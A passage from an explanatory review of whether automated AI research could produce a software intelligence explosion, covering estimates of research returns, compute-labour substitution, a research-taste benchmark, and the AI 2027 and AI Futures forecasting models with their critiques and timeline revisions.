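Research effort here includes both people and computing power. The ratio of the two growth rates equals r only if progress is steady. If progress has sped up, effort has more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r is higher than the ratio. If effort triples every year and β is near 1, progress that doubles its pace over two years would add about 0.3 to r. Ho and Whitfill think the rise of reasoning models may have marked such an acceleration, but they had to assume a constant pace because their data contain only an average growth rate.

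They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their statistical method comes from *Estimating Idea Production*, a 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. The method starts with a wide range of plausible values for λ and β, centred on values that imply exponential growth, and narrows the range to fit the data.

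Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and list the 90% intervals without naming the fields. The last interval must be for language models, because Ho and Whitfill write that the whole interval for that field is above 1. The labels for the other two are correct only if Chan and colleagues kept Ho and Whitfill's order. The last column is based on Li and colleagues' assumption that the logarithm of r follows a bell curve.

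| Field | 90% interval for r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (probably) | 0.727–2.094 | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning (probably) | 0.380–2.708 | 51% |
| Language models | 1.069–3.212 | 97% |

The interval that Li and colleagues used for their illustration therefore seems to describe image-recognition software. The interval for language models would have given a much higher chance of a singularity. Language models are more relevant to automated research, but their narrower interval doesn't mean that the data behind it are better.

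### One trend per field

Each estimate rests on a single average growth rate for software. A single trend can at best determine the ratio of λ to β, so estimates of their separate values depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above 1 unrealistic, though their own estimates average 1.40. Computer chess has better data, because the ratings of chess programs form a series over many years.

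With r still at 1.39, a λ of 0.5 would move the blow-up in the worked example from 17 months to 46.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network. These connections owe much to work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out, but including all vision papers would add many irrelevant ones. The error doesn't affect the estimate of r if the missing effort grew at the same pace as the counted effort. Otherwise, it shifts the estimate in proportion.

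Training efficiency is also an incomplete measure of software quality. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training and better software around the model, so the true r could be higher. But some of the measured gains may have depended on larger computers, in which case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

### An estimate from company data

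To avoid counting papers, Ho and Whitfill also used data from OpenAI for 2022–2025. Each year, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field roughly tripled. These rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1 in natural logarithms.

Combining staff and computing power into one measure of effort requires weights. If a company minimises its costs, the last dollar spent on each input brings equal progress. Each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1%. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which gives computing a share of 59%. Ho and Whitfill put the share at 75% after counting only research staff and adding equity and other research costs, and they use the average of the two figures, 67%.

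Effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.95. This is just below the threshold, whereas the estimate of r for language models based on paper counts is almost twice as high.

During a software-driven explosion, however, AI labour would grow while the stock of chips stayed roughly the same. If the two inputs have an elasticity of substitution of 1, only labour's one-third weight counts, so Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate of r by three. All their central estimates then fall below 1. The table repeats the calculation for several estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collected, including an estimate of tenfold growth from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

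| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | r with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, frontier models | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole training process | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold | Whole training process | 2.0 | 0.66 |

The last column depends on the 67% weight, which comes from budgets rather than any observed effect of computing power on progress. Data on past progress cannot confirm the weight, because staff and computing power both grew throughout. The same data would put the returns to labour at 1.3 if computing power had contributed nothing, and at zero if it had contributed everything. A software-driven singularity requires computing power to have a weight below 16% if efficiency triples every year, or at most 53% if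 it grows tenfold.

### Whether researchers can replace computers

An elasticity of 1 is only a convenient assumption. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies' use of computing power relative to labour changed with the relative prices of the two.

Ho and Whitfill report that labour and computing power appeared to be substitutes in the version of this analysis that counted all computing power alike, but very strong complements in the version that allowed for the need to run experiments near the scale of the largest models. Strong complements are of little use without each other.

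The same history can imply a high or a low elasticity, depending on how computing power is measured. Suppose computing power becomes 10 times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies buy 100 times as much of it per researcher. Because 100 is 10 squared, the elasticity appears to be 2. But suppose a frontier training run also uses 100 times as much computing power as before. An experiment at that scale now costs 10 times as much relative to pay, and companies run as many per researcher as they used to. The elasticity measured in frontier-scale experiments is therefore zero.

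The disagreement is therefore about what researchers need, and more price data would not settle it. Total computing power is the right measure if researchers can learn from small experiments which ideas will work at full scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and could plausibly learn to do it better. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales.

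Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* offers another reply to the compute objection. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could complete them faster and faster. If the number of useful experiments doubled whenever software quality doubled, effort would again grow in step with quality, and the threefold cut would disappear. Chan and colleagues explain why this does not work if experiments have to match the frontier. Better algorithms make the frontier model equally more efficient, so if developers use the savings to train a stronger model, the next experiments have to match that model.

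Software progress could accelerate greatly even under a strict compute limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of about 0.83 means that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If labour and compute have equal weights, the maximum speed-up is fourfold at an elasticity of 0.67 and about a thousandfold at 0.91. A finite maximum rules out a singularity, but at 0.83 about 800 times as much labour would be enough for a tenfold acceleration, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

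People who doubt such limits reply that computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either researchers or computing power becoming a hard bottleneck. This is good evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution between researchers and raw computing power. It is weaker evidence about frontier-scale experiments, because the number of those per researcher has changed much less.

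### Gains that need larger computers

Algorithms can depend on computing power even when the experiments that led to them were small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that algorithmic progress was faster for large models than for small ones. The 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold figures in the table come from this paper. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps large training runs greatly but small ones relatively little.

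Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters by comparing two formulas for capability C, where T is training compute and A the quality of the algorithms:

C = A·T and C = min(A, T)·T.

Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten in both formulas. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by ten again in the first formula but has no effect in the second, because the new algorithms need computers that nobody has. A history in which T was always greater than A would look the same under both formulas, although only the first allows software to keep improving on fixed hardware.

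The second formula is an extreme case, and Cunningham and colleagues explain the pattern differently. Companies expected to have ever larger computers, so they looked for algorithms that would work well on them. If their stock of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued that growing hardware made past discoveries easier, because each new scale gave researchers easy ideas that nobody had been able to try before. In a software-driven explosion, these new ideas would stop appearing, which is a reason to lower r even if the historical estimate is accurate. He had already lowered his median estimate to about 3 because larger computers had not increased the number of experiments at the frontier. An r of 3 is near the top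 of the interval for language models, and the threefold cut would leave it barely high enough for an explosion.

### When acceleration sustains itself

The condition r > 1 applies to research that AI has fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that also applies when people still do part of the research. They ask how a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency A affects the speed of further improvement, dA/dt, if the number of people and computing power stay the same.

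There are two effects. Existing knowledge changes the speed by (1 − β)%, which includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Better algorithms also raise AI capability by a%, each 1% of capability adds b% to research effort, and each 1% of effort adds λ% to the speed. The speed therefore changes by (1 − β) + λ·a·b per cent. If this is more than 1%, dA/dt rises faster than A and the growth rate increases. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

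r·a·b > 1.

If AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to A, then a·b = 1 and the condition is again r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because efficiency, staff and the stock of chips have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability as e^ECI, so 1% more capability means 0.01 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, so a is about 6.5 if better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The condition then requires b to be above 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means that each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

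Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made no difference to research then and has since multiplied its productivity by four, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added ln(4)/16, or about 0.09, to the log of productivity. Productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. From the gap between fourfold and 12-fold, Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining.

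Small changes to this calculation can change the result a lot. Even if the fourfold figure is correct, it applies only to human labour. If labour accounts for a third of effort and the elasticity is 1, a fourfold gain for researchers raises total effort by only 60%, and the estimate falls to 0.03.

Other changes make the threshold easier to reach. The figure of 0.09 is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect of each point is growing. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last 9 of the 16 points, the recent value would be 0.154, which is exactly the threshold. The threshold is also inversely proportional to r, so the average would reach it if r were 1.8.

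The calculation also leaves out several sources of growth, such as the extra chips and data that higher revenue can pay for, which Cunningham and colleagues treat in a separate, slower economic loop. Data on how much companies spend on running AI for research would allow a more direct estimate of b, but these data are missing. In their model, b equals this spending as a share of all research costs, multiplied by γ, which measures how much an improvement in AI is worth relative to running more copies of it. Estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3, so one ECI point is worth about 16% to 35% more copies. At the upper value, companies would have to spend just over half of their research budget on running AI for b to reach 0.154. At the lower value, b would fall slightly short even if they spent the whole budget this way.

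Returns to spending on AI may also diminish quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors continued to find improvements at about $2,500 per 1% increase in speed.

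An acceleration could also end early or remain narrow. If training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can never fall by more than half. The condition for acceleration might hold until AI exhausts the gains from that process, and then fail. Alternatively, acceleration might continue only in skills that are easy to check, such as optimising code, while a lack of data holds back other abilities.

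### Choosing experiments

Even if computing power for experiments is scarce, AI could speed up research by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) calls this skill experimental taste and measures it by the computing power it saves. A model that needs 20 hours on a graphics processor to match what the best human expert achieved in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

The benchmark has eight unpublished research tasks, including selecting training data and defending models against hostile prompts. To separate taste from programming skill, the tested model only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100 processor. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours in total.

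Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same AI programmer. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The 20 models tested, released between 2023 and 2026, made six attempts per task.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 1.15–4.37 |
| Doubling time of the multiplier, 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 months | 6.6–54 |
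| Doubling time of the multiplier since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 1.7–5.0 |
| Doubling time of the final score relative to the expert, whole period | 14.6 months | 8.4–29.8 |

Opus 5.5 achieved this at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. But the sharp acceleration appears only in the compute multiplier. Final scores on the same tasks improved steadily, with no significant break in the trend.

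Both results can be true, because progress within an attempt usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the last 5%. A model that ends at 95% has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1, so raising the score by about 5% doubles the multiplier. Some of the acceleration since December 2025 may therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the curve of score against time. The multiplier is still the relevant measure for forecasting research speed, provided that frontier research follows the same curves.

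The tasks are easier than frontier research because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and models do not have to decide which problems are worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The best human researchers checked how much results varied by chance before trusting a small improvement, which one of the strongest models rarely did.

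None of the 540 labelled submissions from models contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the lack of invention does not distinguish models from experts on tasks of this length.

### From 51% to 88%

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. Some of its simulations produce a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, taste doubles about every 8 ECI points, and 51% of simulations have such a singularity. Taste as measured by TasteVal has recently doubled every 4.6 points. Using that figure instead raises the share to 88% and moves the median date of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

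This requires several assumptions:

- Taste improves as fast per ECI point in frontier research as on tasks that use a single processor.
- The rate since December 2025 continues.
- Skills that TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters from August 2026 are right.

Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The 95% interval for the doubling, 3.1 to 8.8 points, includes the original value of 8, so the benchmark data alone are compatible with no change to the 51%.

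They also added taste to the condition of Cunningham and colleagues. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experimental computing power 0.151 more effective per ECI point, in logarithms. If AI directs all experiments, the condition becomes

0.151 × (share spent on experiments) + γ × (share spent on running AI) > 0.154.

In a company that spends nothing on human researchers, this condition holds for almost any division of the budget if γ is above 0.21, as it is in most of the estimated range. The condition is much harder to meet while the company still pays human researchers. If it spent 60% on experiments, 30% on people and 10% on running AI, the left side would be at most 0.12. Adding the two terms also assumes that γ does not already include taste. If AI researchers improve partly by choosing better experiments, the formula counts that gain twice.

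### Experiments that would narrow the range

The easiest way to improve the estimates of r and b would be for companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. These figures would replace guesses, but they would describe only small changes around current budgets.

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how far labour can replace computing power by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, perhaps by using AI in place of people. They add that companies could simply ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

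The size of the change is critical. The table shows how much research effort rises if only labour increases. It uses the formula for combining inputs from the earlier discussion of scarce inputs, with equal weights.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 30 times |

A hundredfold change in research effort could distinguish an elasticity that prevents a singularity from one that allows it, whereas a manager's guess about a doubling could not. AI labour makes such a change affordable. TasteVal includes a small trial of this kind, in which Claude Opus 5.0 had to think for longer between experiments. It used computing power an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently (interval 0.86 to 2.18), at 53% higher total cost. The interval is too wide to show whether the extra thinking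 helped.

A randomised trial could also measure b by giving research teams AI models of different strength. If the models were one ECI point apart, the trial would have to detect a 15% difference in research output, which is smaller than the margin of error in METR's trials with developers. If they were five points apart, research output at the threshold would differ by slightly more than a factor of two.

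Other experiments would separate the sources of past gains. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on the same data to see how much progress came from better data. They could also train the models at several sizes to see which gains depend on scale. Ho and Whitfill would consider an intelligence explosion less likely if most gains came from data, though they note that AI could also produce and filter data.

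One commenter on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* doubts that such studies would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would prefer to examine what prevents AI from automating particular research tasks. Examining those obstacles would help predict when full automation might arrive, but it would not show how the pace of progress would change afterwards. The most informative test of scale, checking whether ideas from small experiments work in the largest models, is also the most expensive. It requires enough computing power for a frontier training run, which few organisations outside the leading companies have.

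## Simulation models and forecasters' dates

Simulations predict a date by combining estimates of uplift, returns and computing power, which each describe one part of AI research. The modeller chooses a range of plausible values for every uncertain input. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the equations forward and records when AI reaches a milestone. After thousands of runs, the recorded dates form a probability distribution. The milestones are finite, such as AI that can replace a company's programmers, so a run without a blow-up date can still produce a date for the distribution.

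### Models built on computing power

Early forecasters compared computers with the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg based their dates on how many operations a brain performs per second. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to a brain. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

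Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added feedback from automated research. It splits software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute (the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency) grows. Automation speeds up research, which improves software and raises effective compute again. The modeller has to guess how much effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks, and how much less would be enough for the first 20%.

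With Davidson's own inputs, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything, arrives in 2040 in the model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* offers a simulation with 10,000 draws and another with more aggressive assumptions about the computing power needed for full automation. It also tests which inputs matter most, but describes this analysis as superficial. Later events provided a better test of how much the inputs matter. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and updating these inputs without changing the equations moves the median date about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

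Epoch AI's GATE (2025) estimates the computing power needed for AGI in the same way and also models investment across the economy. With its median inputs, AGI arrives in 2034. Both models continue beyond full automation of research, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that neither team claims to model that period well. Their dates are therefore a better guide to when an intelligence explosion could begin than to how fast it would be.

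### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median date, but they published a timelines model to show that it was plausible. The model predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

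The simpler of the two models in AI 2027's "Timelines Forecast" extrapolates METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. Eli Lifland put the horizon of a superhuman coder at ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks. They gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite around the start of 2029.

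A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The blow-up date depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shrink. The starting horizon does not affect that date and has little effect on when a high finite threshold is reached. The table shows how long it would take to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold (20,000 working hours) from different starting horizons.

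| Starting horizon | Months needed, if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months needed, if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 | 73 |
| 1 second | 42 | 117 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 234 |

On the shrinking curve, a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. When a Reddit user entered a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, the most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulation also included slower curves.

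In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the modellers accept the arithmetic but argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling the horizon depends on how capable AI already is. For example, if each doubling has always taken 10% less time than the one before, and the doubling time is 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes takes about 160 years.

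The reply makes the curve more coherent without making the date more certain. For a given current doubling time, the shrinkage rate still determines the blow-up date, and the 10% rate was a guess, held fixed in the original simulations. At 5%, the 45 months would become 90.

The modellers' main argument for shrinking doubling times is that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, which exponential growth cannot reach in finite time. They also think that long tasks all draw on similar skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than going from one minute to two. Even if both arguments are right, they do not show when the acceleration becomes noticeable. Lifland's intuition is that it starts at horizons of weeks to months, later than in his model. titotal fitted two accelerating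 curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's data. They fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

### What the authors changed

titotal also noticed that the model gave implausible results for the past. It assumed that AI speeds up research more and more, but when run backwards, it put the speed of research in 2022 at about 0.6 times what it would have been without AI. This turned out to be a programming error. Lifland's estimates were 1.1 times the normal speed in 2025 and 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. Halfway between them, the program used their geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had intended to average only the gains above 1, which gives 1.87.

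Fixing this error delayed the median date by nine months. This fix and other corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal concludes that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The modellers reply that people have to make decisions about the future anyway, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of modelling, but a date that moves by more than two years after a few corrections is too fragile to plan around.

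In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which dates several milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can fully automate AI research, with research taste equal to the best human's |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
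| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

Before the Automated Coder arrives, the main feedback comes from faster coding. Faster coding then helps less because experiments need scarce computing power, and research taste becomes more important. With Lifland's inputs, 38% of simulations had a taste-only singularity, in which better taste is enough to keep progress accelerating. Superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within one year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. In some of the others, acceleration stopped until more computing power became available.

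With median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old model with shrinking doubling times predicted January 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the difference.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
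| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

The first change partly corrects a conceptual error in the old model, which ignored diminishing returns. This was equivalent to setting β to zero in Jones's equation, so a permanent doubling of research speed would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency for ever.

### Which inputs move the date

Even after researchers corrected the structure, the date still depended heavily on a few inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) varied each input in turn while sampling the others from their ranges. The date was most sensitive to how quickly returns to software research diminish and how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. The other inputs had modest effects. METR found the AI Futures Model's conclusions fairly robust to simplification, but the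 two models use similar inputs, so their agreement does not show that those inputs are right.

The shape of the time-horizon curve affects the AI Futures Model's forecasts as much as any structural change does. In December 2025, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo reported that replacing shrinking doubling times with constant ones moved the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Using a constant doubling time of about four months, the faster pace seen since 2024, moved the forecast back to 2030.

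AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that new data can change the inputs substantially. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. If the horizon grew from 2.4 hours (a fifth of Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon) with a constant doubling time, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time would bring the date forward by about 17 months, and his lower horizon requirement would then bring it forward by about six more.

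Because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date it. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift. In its simplest form, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate, so

time left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1)/(current uplift − 1)].

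Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The table varies one of these estimates at a time, using alternatives also discussed in the update.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, the low end of METR's second trial | 44 | April 2030 |
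| Current uplift of 4, from Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's surveys | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed, as in the full model | 25 | September 2028 |

The final threshold matters least, which is an advantage over time horizons. Current uplift matters most, but the evidence for it is mainly unreliable trials and staff opinions.

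All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for the full one.

The August version also simulates the training that AI needs before it can benefit from better algorithms. This makes very fast explosions less likely, as expected from the earlier results on generation time. By contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark of research taste would make the predicted date of superintelligence more than a year earlier.

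The forecasters also use their judgement to adjust the model's output. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead lowered these figures to 60% and 80% because they seemed overconfident.

### The move to 2027

In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031. By August 2026, he gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress substantially. These estimates are not yet settling around one year, though even a well-calibrated forecaster may have to change a date quickly when surprising evidence arrives.

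After an investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. At the low end of METR's range, the same 80% share would mean that AI alone makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

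This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is already accelerating its own development, and it goes well beyond what public capability scores had shown by September. But it is hard for outsiders to check. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Those bottlenecks determine whether a twofold acceleration will grow or level off. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

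### What surveys and forecasting platforms ask

Surveys ask people for a date instead of calculating one from equations. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can submit a prediction and revise it later. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

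| Source | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | All occupations become fully automatable | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system "devised, tested, and publicly announced" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "general" AI system "devised, tested, and publicly announced" | October 2032 |
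| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

None of these questions is about a singularity. Machines could become better than people at every task without speeding up their own development. AI research could also accelerate greatly before AI meets the robotics requirement in Metaculus's question about a general system.

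Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median estimate of the chance that it does was 80%. Someone who accepted both that figure and the experts' median date of 2050 would give only a 40% chance of AGI by then.

The two AI Impacts results are difficult to reconcile. Machines that do every task better than people could also do every occupation, yet the median for occupations is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey instructions were to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Many respondents probably answered the two questions without comparing them. Even within one definition, wording can shift estimates by ten to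 fifteen years, depending for example on whether respondents give the probability by a given year or the year in which the probability reaches a given level.

Forecasts have generally moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for all occupations from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on Metaculus questions about AGI have moved from about fifty years away to about five. They consider the agreement in direction a stronger signal than any single date. But survey respondents read about the same new models, and often about each other's forecasts, so their revisions are not independent.

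### The record so far

There is little evidence on whether either method works, because nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge forecasters' accuracy. In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, a date that has now passed, and in 1999 he moved his prediction to 2040.

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it made many short-term predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%.

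The pace of progress relative to the scenario can be converted into a date for full automation of coding. The scenario allowed 1.75 years for this, from April 2025 to the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, it would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027. The result depends on the method used to average the predictions. In February, different averages gave paces from 58%, which implies April 2028, to 84%, which implies May 2027.

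The calculation also assumes that real progress will keep lagging the scenario by a constant proportion, although the scenario's most important claim is that feedback will make progress much faster. Predictions for 2025 and early 2026 mainly test the trends before that acceleration, and someone who expected steady exponential growth could have made similar ones.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, but it reported misses as well as successes. In August, it noted that China had apparently not consolidated its AI companies into one national effort, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026. A survey showed no progress towards the predicted level of public attention to AI. Uplift was also well behind the scenario, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. Three months later, METR's new estimate put AI-driven acceleration ahead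 of schedule.

Experts' shorter-term forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These errors are a reason to move forecasts of AI capabilities earlier, but they don't show whether progress will accelerate towards a singularity.

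### Pauses and regulation

Governments and companies could also change the date on purpose. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documentation implied that its forecasters had adjusted for deliberate slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none. Since then, all their forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible.

Assuming no substantial slowdown in development makes the forecasts clearer but harder to test. If companies or governments do slow development substantially, a missed date in 2027 would not count against the forecasters. They would need to specify in advance what counts as a substantial slowdown and publish a second date that allows for the chance of one. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the expected date would change under different policies, which would be more useful to a government than a single probability.

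In the simple uplift model, if a pause froze uplift for a year and growth then resumed at the old rate, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder would move from May 2028 to May 2029. If a limit on computing power instead doubled uplift's doubling time, the date would move to early 2030.

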